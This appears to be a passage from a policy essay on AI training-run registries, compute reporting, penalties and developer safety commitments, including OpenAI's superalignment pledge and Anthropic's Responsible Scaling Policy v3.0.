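Runs are a better unit than models for checking compute, because the totals for two models can include the same pre-training. Suppose a developer uses 2 × 10^26 FLOP for pre-training, then builds two models from the result, using another 4 × 10^25 for a coding model and 6 × 10^25 for a research model. The models' totals are 2.4 × 10^26 and 2.6 × 10^26, which add up to 5 × 10^26, but the developer's processors performed only 3 × 10^26 operations. An inspector comparing the filings with an electricity bill needs the lower figure.

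A registry of runs also covers runs that fail or produce a model nobody releases. Each run could have a number, and the entry for a released model could list the runs that contributed to it. In the example, the later runs are each below 10^26, so the duty to register would have to include runs that build on a registered one. Developers could report small fine-tuning jobs as a single total.

### Figures or ranges?

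A regulator needs a best estimate as well as a range. If a developer files only "0.8 to 1.2 × 10^26", the regulator can't tell which side of the Californian threshold the developer believes its model is on. A best estimate of "1.0 × 10^26" without a range doesn't show how sure the developer is.

McKernon and colleagues would require the compute figure to be within 10 percent of an independent assessment, compared with 30 percent in the EU. The 10 percent margin is probably too strict, since the two usual methods of calculating compute differ by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Their margins are also inconsistent. They allow an error of 10 percent in the parameters and 5 percent in the training tokens, but a developer that overstated both by those amounts and multiplied them would overstate compute by 15.5 percent.

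A range may be enough for the public. An exact figure can reveal other secrets, because training compute is roughly six times the number of active parameters times the number of tokens. Suppose a developer publishes a pre-training figure of 2.4 × 10^26 FLOP, and a competitor has learned that the model has 400 billion active parameters. The competitor can work out that the developer used about 100 trillion tokens. If the developer had published "1 to 3 × 10^26" instead, the competitor could only have worked out that the number of tokens was between about 42 and 125 trillion.

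### Who may see an entry?

Hadfield and colleagues would keep the technical details confidential to protect trade secrets, but then fewer people could notice a mistake. An engineer who worked on a run couldn't spot a false figure in an entry she wasn't allowed to see, and outside researchers couldn't compare the figure with their own estimates. New York's new AI testing centre already has a related problem, because it can study only what companies disclose publicly, according to Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models*.

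New York makes some of its records public and keeps others confidential. It will publish a list of the developers that have filed, without their contact details. The Act, as published by the New York State Senate, exempts incident reports and summaries of internal risks from public-records requests, but lets the office share them with other government bodies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests that states could exchange such reports securely through a platform that financial regulators already have.

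A registry of training runs could make some fields public and reserve others for the regulator. The public would see who carried out each run and when, its approximate compute, and any promises about release. Promises should be public because customers may rely on them. Only the regulator would see the exact compute, the parameters and the hardware.

### Who should sign it?

New York's three contacts answer the government's questions, but the section does not require them to vouch for the statement. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which covers American financial reporting, is stricter. It requires the chief executive and chief financial officer of a listed company to sign each quarterly and annual report. They must certify that, to their knowledge, the report contains no materially false statement, and that they have evaluated the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs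 a false certification can go to prison for up to 10 years, or 20 if the violation is wilful.

An executive who could go to prison for signing a false figure has good reason to ask where the figure came from. Requiring a signature also helps when one team knows the true figure and another files it, because the signatory has to answer for both teams.

But a signature doesn't prove what the signer knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the healthcare company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive prosecuted under the Sarbanes-Oxley certification rules. Five of the company's former finance chiefs pleaded guilty over a $2.7 billion accounting fraud, but a jury acquitted Scrushy in 2005.

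An AI company's chief executive can't personally count operations, so the head of computing could certify the count for each run. The chief executive could certify that the list of runs is complete, because inspectors find that claim hardest to check and the chief executive is in the best position to ask every team. For a capability assessment, the signer should certify only that the tests took place and that the filing reports them fairly, since nobody could honestly certify that a model is safe in every use.

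### Updates and corrections

New York requires a new statement every two years, or sooner if there is a material change or the model changes hands. McKernon and colleagues prefer an update every six months because they think quarterly filings would put constant pressure on developers and yearly ones would go out of date. If training compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles in six months and grows sixteenfold in two years.

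A registry of training runs can rely mostly on reports triggered by events, such as the end of a run, a release or a substantial change of plan. A confirmation every six months would still be useful, because it would make the developer check for events it had forgotten to report.

Developers will also make honest mistakes. The US Environmental Protection Agency encourages companies to report their own violations. A company can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports a violation within 21 days of discovering it, before the agency or someone else finds it, and corrects it, usually within 60 days. It may still have to pay back any money it gained from the violation.

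New York is less lenient about false disclosure statements. The section has no good-faith exception or penalty-free period, although the office must give notice and hold a hearing before imposing a fine. The Act does let developers amend incident reports when they learn more.

A penalty-free period for corrections could let a developer file a low figure and correct it only if an inspector seemed likely to notice. The registry could prevent this by waiving the penalty only for errors that the developer corrects within 30 days of discovering them, and not for errors that it knew of when it filed or that the regulator had already asked about.

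Correcting a declared figure also should not cancel duties the developer already had. If a developer corrects 9.7 × 10^25 to 1.02 × 10^26, its model was above the Californian threshold all along. The developer would avoid a fine for the wrong figure, but it would have to carry out the overdue duties promptly.

### Filings from cloud providers

The think tank CNAS (2023) recommended that the US government track data centres capable of producing frontier models and require identity checks on customers who use large amounts of compute. Belfield suggests that auditors receive detailed but anonymous reports of how the largest data centres are used. Anonymity protects customers, but it would prevent auditors from matching a report to a particular developer's registry entry.

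A cloud provider could file the customer's name, the type of processor, the dates and the processor-hours with the registry. It wouldn't need to know what the customer computed. If a developer split a run between three providers, the regulator could add up their filings.

The compute provider may not be fully independent of the developer. Google, for example, supplies computing to Anthropic, has invested in it, and trains competing models. If a company trains in its own data centres, the registry would have no second filing to compare with the company's own.

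### A sample entry

The table shows what Larkfield AI, an invented company, might file about one training run. The last column gives the legal effects a registry law could attach to each field.

| Field | Value | Method | Uncertainty | Who may see it | Legal effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run | Larkfield run 7; pre-training from 15 March to 14 May 2027 | Job records | None | Public | Duty of accuracy |
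| Planned compute, filed 1 March | 2.0 × 10^26 FLOP | Planned parameters and tokens, plus an allowance for later training | 1.5 to 2.5 × 10^26 | Regulator; the public sees "above 10^26" | Duty of accuracy (it must be an honest plan); change of status |
| Final compute, filed 30 August | 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP: 1.9 × 10^26 for pre-training, 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, 1 × 10^25 for private synthetic data | Processor logs, compared with parameters and tokens | ±10 percent | Regulator; the public sees "1 to 3 × 10^26" | Duty of accuracy; change of status |
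| Size and data | 400 billion active parameters; 80 trillion tokens | Model settings and data logs | Parameters exact; tokens ±1 percent | Regulator | Duty of accuracy |
| Pre-training hardware | 100,000 rented processors; 144 million processor-hours | Cloud bill; the provider files its own figure | ±1 percent | Regulator | Duty of accuracy for both companies |
| Cyberattack capability | Below Larkfield's "high" level, which requires success in at least 5 percent of attempts | 300 attempts at a named set of tasks, with refusal safeguards off | No successes; true rate could be up to 1 percent | Public sees the result; regulator sees the tasks and logs | Duty of accuracy |
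| Release condition | No release unless safeguard X checks all customer traffic | Release checklist and monitoring logs | None; one unchecked request would break the promise | Public | Duty of performance |
| Security of the weights | Two employees must approve every copy | Access logs | A copy made outside the system may leave no log | Regulator, at Larkfield's offices | Duties of accuracy and performance |
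| Signatures | Head of computing for the count; chief executive for the list of runs | Signed statements | Limited to what the signers know after reasonable checks | Public | Duty of accuracy |

Larkfield divides its final compute into parts because regulators count compute differently. The total is 2.3 × 10^26 under the European Commission's rules, but Larkfield could argue for 2.2 × 10^26 in California by leaving out the synthetic data. Each regulator can calculate its own total from the parts on file, so Larkfield doesn't have to fill in a different form for each.

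The cloud provider's filing makes a large understatement risky. If each processor can perform 10^15 operations a second, 144 million processor-hours allow at most 5.2 × 10^26 operations. By Larkfield's pre-training figure, the processors achieved about 37 percent of that, which is normal. If Larkfield had declared 9 × 10^25 to stay below 10^26, the share would have been about 17 percent, low enough for the regulator to ask why.

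Suppose on 10 October Larkfield discovers that it left out 2 × 10^25 FLOP used for synthetic data it later discarded. It has until 9 November to change the total to 2.5 × 10^26 FLOP without a penalty. The head of computing has to sign again, but the public range stays the same.

### Trade secrets and the security of the registry

Developers will object that even a confidential registry would hold their most valuable information. McKernon and colleagues would limit the description of a model's architecture so that nobody could use it to copy the model, and they wouldn't initially ask where the training data came from. The main secret left in the registry would be the scale of a run. News of an unusually large run could move a listed developer's share price, so registry staff would need the same kind of trading restrictions as other officials with inside information.

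The registry would also attract spies and criminals. In January 2024, an intruder broke into a US government system that held chemical plants' security plans. The agency responsible for the system found no evidence of data being copied, but warned that the intruder might have had access to the plans. A registry that recorded how each developer guards its models would create a similar risk.

The safest way to protect the registry's data is to collect less of it. In the sample entry, the regulator inspects Larkfield's security records at the company's offices and keeps only a note of the result. Illinois already lets developers require auditors to read unredacted documents on site. Inspections take more staff time than an online form, but anyone who stole the database would then learn how large the run was, not how to steal the model.

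### Burden and duplicate filings

Most of the information in the sample entry should already exist. A company that rents 100,000 processors for two months has the bill, and its engineers need the logs to keep the run going. Preparing the capability tests would take much more work, but large developers already have to summarise their risk assessments when they release a model.

Duplicate filings are a more serious burden. A developer might have to send similar information to California, New York, Illinois and the European Commission, under different definitions and deadlines. McKernon and colleagues recommend common international standards and suggest that one country could accept another's registration. Filing the components of each figure would help, but governments would still have to agree on who may see them.

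### Runs below the threshold

A compute threshold will miss some models that matter. McKernon and colleagues estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every eight to nine months. If it halves every eight months, performance that took 10^26 FLOP to reach would take 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP two years later.

They therefore suggest also requiring registration if a model is trained on at least 10^14 tokens or has at least 10^12 active parameters. The token threshold would catch a model with 100 billion active parameters trained on 10^14 tokens, which takes only about 6 × 10^25 FLOP to train.

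They would also lower the compute threshold to 10^23 FLOP for models trained mainly on data from certain dangerous fields, including biological weapons and cyberattacks, or shown to make dangerous activities easier. This would catch small specialised models, but it might also catch many ordinary coding models, because they can help a beginner with hacking. A registry meant for a few frontier runs could then have hundreds of entries.

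Hadfield and colleagues argue that registration would at least separate responsible developers from those who deserve closer scrutiny. That works only if the government can identify developers who haven't registered, and a company training a small model on a few thousand processors may not stand out in any cloud provider's filings.

A narrower rule would require registration, whatever the compute, when a developer's own tests place a model at a high level of dangerous capability. This would avoid guessing capability from compute, and large developers already define such levels in their frameworks. However, a developer that never ran the tests would not have to register.

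## Does binding developers to their declarations make them declare less?

Enforcement may lead developers to promise less, but nobody has yet shown that it does. A developer that faces penalties for what it writes can write something vaguer. Anthropic dropped its best-known safety promise eight weeks after SB 53 took effect in California, but it gave reasons other than the law, and those fit the evidence better. AI companies were also already making vague commitments when nobody could enforce them.

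### The case that enforcement rewards vagueness

Suppose a developer is choosing between two sentences for its safety framework: "We will not deploy without safeguard X" and "We will apply appropriate safeguards before deployment". The argument that enforcement pushes it towards the vaguer one goes like this:

1. The developer chooses its own wording.
2. An investigator can prove a breach of the precise sentence by finding one release without X. To prove a breach of the vague one, the investigator has to show that the safeguards were inappropriate, and experts may disagree about that.
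3. The precise sentence is therefore more likely to lead to a penalty, even if the developer would behave the same way under either.
4. Precision brings the developer too little benefit to make up for this risk.
5. So a developer that wants to avoid penalties will write the vague sentence, and the public will learn less than if neither sentence were enforceable.

Binding developers to their declarations makes them declare less mainly when the declarations are promises. Required figures leave less room for vagueness. For example, a developer that must report its compute to the European Commission to two significant figures can't write "a large amount" instead.

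Research on American securities law gives the argument some support. Jonathan Rogers and Andrew Van Buskirk found in 2009 that companies tended to disclose less after shareholders sued them over their disclosures. Marilyn Johnson, Ron Kasznik and Karen Nelson had earlier found that high-technology companies issued more forecasts in the year after Congress created the safe harbour for forward-looking statements. Neither result proves that liability was the cause, since a company that has just been sued may also have less good news to forecast. But the results make it plausible that developers would declare less if their declarations were binding.

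### Three ways to reduce the incentive

A legislature can limit a developer's choice of wording by requiring specific content. SB 53 lists ten topics that a framework must cover but sets no standard for what a developer says about them. A stricter law could require developers to state which test they use, what result triggers a safeguard, and who may waive it. A developer could still answer "we decide case by case", but readers would then know that it had no fixed rule.

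Vague wording protects a developer only if the developer's own text is the main source of its duties. The EU sets a minimum standard by requiring providers of models with systemic risk to mitigate that risk whatever their frameworks say. A precise framework helps a provider show compliance, because the provider can point to the safeguards it chose and explain why they are enough.

Deciding what the legal minimum should be is difficult. Anthropic (2026) reported that the capability levels it had set in advance were "far more ambiguous" than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high either. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. A legal minimum that relied on such tests could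 be out of date before anyone enforced it. It would be easier to set minimum procedures, such as testing every model before release and keeping the logs.

SB 53's good-faith exception covers statements but not breaches of a developer's own framework, which is the kind of declaration developers have most reason to make vague. Legislators could extend the exception to a developer that reasonably misread its own rule, reported the breach promptly and corrected it. A registry's penalty-free period for corrections would give similar protection to developers that declared wrong figures. But if the exception also covered developers that broke a promise because it was inconvenient, the promise would bind them to very little.

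### How much does a precise promise cost?

A simple model of deterrence is:

Expected penalty = probability of detection × fine

"Detection" here means someone discovers and proves the breach. Suppose a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue could earn an extra $50 million by releasing a model early, without a required safeguard. The table assumes a 10 percent chance of detection and the maximum fine.

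| | California, one violation | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1.2 billion (3 percent of turnover) |
| Time the developer takes to earn it | 13 minutes | 11 days |
| Expected penalty at 10 percent detection | $100,000 | $120 million |
| Detection probability at which the penalty equals the $50 million gain | None; even certain detection is not enough | About 4 percent |

California's fine for a single violation could not deter this developer even if the attorney general caught every breach. The vetoed SB 1047 would have tied penalties to the cost of training. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, a developer whose model caused serious harm or posed an imminent risk to public safety could have paid up to 10 percent of the model's compute cost for a first offence and 30 percent for later ones. For a model that cost $1 billion in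 compute, the maximum penalties would have been $100 million and $300 million.

The same formula can estimate how much a developer saves in expected penalties when a rule is vague. Suppose investigators discover 10 percent of breaches and can prove 90 percent of those if the rule is precise, but only 20 percent if it is vague. The overall probability of a penalty is then 9 percent under the precise rule and 2 percent under the vague one. In California, the vague rule reduces the expected penalty from $90,000 to $20,000. That $70,000 difference is less than this developer earns in a minute, so it gives the developer little reason to rewrite its framework in vaguer terms.

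At the EU's maximum fine, the difference would be $84 million. That is a substantial incentive, but it exists only where the Commission's case depends on the developer's wording rather than on the Act's duties.

The calculation leaves out several things that could matter more than the fine:

- **Injunctions.** If a court acting under another law delayed a product that brings in a tenth of this developer's revenue, each month would cost about $330 million in sales.
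- **Lost contracts.** Losing one $200 million customer would cost as much revenue as 200 maximum fines in California.
- **Reputation.** A proven breach could make it harder to recruit staff, and for a listed company worth $1 trillion, a 1 percent fall in the share price would cost shareholders $10 billion.
- **The number and size of fines.** A long lapse might count as many violations, while an authority might impose much less than the maximum.
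- **The benefits of precision.** A specific promise about safeguards may win customers.

Developers can also face some of these consequences without an AI statute. For example, a newspaper can report that a developer broke a promise in its voluntary policy, and this is easier when the promise is precise.

### What happened to voluntary commitments

Legal penalties are probably not the main cause of vagueness, because voluntary commitments can be vague too. The wording of the commitments that AI companies began making to the White House in July 2023 was "often vague", according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), which also points out that nobody created a mechanism to monitor whether companies carried them out. Perhaps the wording had to be loose for competing companies to agree on it.

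The researchers turned the eight commitments into a detailed rubric and scored 16 companies on what they had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The average was just over half. All six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, scored at least 60 percent. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero. A company that protected its weights well but published nothing about it would also have scored zero, so the scores don't measure how often companies broke their commitments.

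The commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 are easier to check because one commitment had a deadline. Twenty companies eventually signed, promising to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, counted 12 companies with such frameworks in early 2026. If that count is complete, at least eight signatories had still not published one a year after the deadline. The count does not show whether the other companies followed theirs.

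Companies have also become less open about their models, according to *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). The index scores companies out of 100 on whether they disclose particular facts, such as those about data, compute and use. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025. Training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about.

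Scores fell before SB 53 took effect, although companies may have been preparing for it. Part of the drop may also be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition included new questions and companies. Scores also depend on effort, since companies that prepared their own reports and engaged more with the researchers did considerably better.

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle of the 2025 ranking. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low score but have little reason to stand out with a high one. If so, concern for reputation alone will not lead the largest developers to be much more precise than their rivals.

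### OpenAI's 20 percent pledge

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people. The company pledged to devote 20 percent of the compute it had secured by then to this work over four years. Because the pledge gave a percentage and a time frame, it looked much more precise than most voluntary commitments.

OpenAI dissolved the team in May 2024, less than a year after forming it, and moved its work into other research groups. Both of the team's leaders had already resigned, Goldman (2024) reported in Fortune. According to Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, people familiar with the team's work said it never received the promised compute. Quartz reported that OpenAI repeatedly turned down the leaders' requests for more processors. A New Yorker investigation later put the team's share at 1 to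 2 percent, according to a brief second-hand summary, daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*.

Even so, it would be hard to prove that OpenAI broke its pledge to give the team a share of the compute it had secured as of July 2023. One of the sources told Fortune that the company never made clear whether it meant 20 percent or 5 percent a year for four years.

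The pledge also covered only compute that OpenAI had already secured, so the promised amount stayed fixed while the company grew. If OpenAI's total doubled to 200 units a year, the promised 5 units would be 2.5 percent of it, and a team with 1 to 2 percent would have received too little. If the total quadrupled to 400, 5 units would be 1.25 percent, and a share of 1 to 2 percent might be enough. On the first reading, the team would have received too little in both cases.

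OpenAI could also argue that it still has time, because the four years do not end until July 2027. It told US senators in 2024 that it had committed the compute to "AI safety" over a multi-year period, which is a broader purpose than superalignment. The commitment would have been much easier to check if OpenAI had promised a named team a minimum number of processor-hours each quarter.

OpenAI had little legal reason to leave these terms unspecified, because no AI statute would have enforced the pledge. It may not have worked out the details, or it may have wanted to stay flexible as demand for processors grew.

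### Anthropic's policy before and after version 3.0

Anthropic changed the wording of its Responsible Scaling Policy around the time SB 53 took effect. The first version, from September 2023, said that its system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if safety measures fell behind, according to PC Gamer. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last before the change, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards.

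The promise had an exception from the start. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless rival was close to causing a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this exception to let Anthropic reduce its safeguards if another developer reached, or was about to reach, one of Anthropic's capability thresholds without equivalent protection.

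Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026.

| Subject | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Inadequate safeguards | Anthropic will not train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe, subject to the exception for competitors | No general promise to pause |
| Protecting weights from state-level attackers | Required for models that could dramatically accelerate AI research | A recommendation for the whole industry |
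| Models that automate AI research | Anthropic will write a case explaining how it has reduced the risks to acceptable levels | A recommendation that developers make a strong argument for safety |
| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Anthropic will maintain or improve them, whatever its competitors do |
| Risk reporting | Anthropic will publish key material from its evaluations | A risk report every three to six months, which also covers some unreleased models |
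| Future safety work | Further standards to follow in later versions | A public roadmap of goals that are "not hard commitments" |

Anthropic now publishes more about its current risks but promises less about what it will do if they grow. Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, but came to value the transparency that the risk reports and roadmap added. They still worried that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would copy the weaker promises without the additional reporting. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments.

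The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had reached a higher threshold, because it would then have had to adopt very costly safeguards or pause. Lawmakers could create the same incentive by imposing expensive duties on developers that declare their own models dangerous. Version 2.2 partly addressed the problem by requiring Anthropic to act as though a model had passed a threshold unless it could show that the model was sufficiently far below it. Anthropic could not then avoid the safeguards by staying silent, but it still judged its own evidence.

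### Was the law the reason?

The timing fits the theory that legal pressure made Anthropic more cautious. The company also took care to keep its voluntary policy separate from its legal duties. According to a footnote in version 3.0, the policy does not use California's definition of catastrophic risk, and Anthropic addresses such laws in separate documents.

But that separation had begun two months earlier, when Anthropic published its compliance framework for SB 53. It was the first major AI company to publish one, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). If Anthropic's main aim was to stop California from enforcing the promise to pause, it had already made considerable progress without deleting the promise.

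The enforceable document also covers some risks that the voluntary one no longer does. As Anthropic describes it, the compliance framework covers cyberattacks and radiological and nuclear weapons, while Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 of the scaling policy dropped all three. SB 53 includes these dangers in its definition of catastrophic risk, so the framework probably covers them because the law requires it. This is the opposite of what one would expect if legal exposure simply made Anthropic say less, though it doesn't show that the compliance framework is more precise.

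Anthropic's own explanation was that if a careful developer paused while competitors continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. It added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Semafor reported that one executive had told Time it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic also said that some safeguards it had expected to need might be impossible for one company to achieve, and that governments had moved slowly.

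Several facts support this account. The exception for reckless competitors dates from 2023, long before SB 53. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, had been pushing for the change since February 2025, five months before California's legislators amended SB 53 to require a published framework. The fines are also small, so legal exposure is unlikely to have been the main reason.

None of this rules out a legal motive, because a company worried about liability might not say so. SB 53's ban on misleading statements about risk management can also apply to voluntary documents, so a developer that doubted it would ever pause would have good reason to withdraw a promise to do so. The public would then lose less than it seems, since the promise was already unreliable. Williams and Freund had thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they preferred honesty about its constraints to a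 commitment it would not follow.

OpenAI's record is also inconclusive. In April 2025, the company added to its Preparedness Framework that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This provision resembles Anthropic's exception and, like it, predates California's duty. After SB 53 took effect, OpenAI applied a narrow reading of its rule on misalignment safeguards to GPT-5.3-Codex. But that dispute was over what an existing rule meant, so it doesn't show that OpenAI made its framework vaguer because of the law.

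A better test would compare developers above and below SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold. Both groups face the same competitors, but only those above it have to follow their frameworks. If companies' promises became vaguer when they crossed the threshold, while those of smaller developers did not, the law would be a likely cause. But very few companies train models large enough for the law to cover, so it could take years to collect enough examples.
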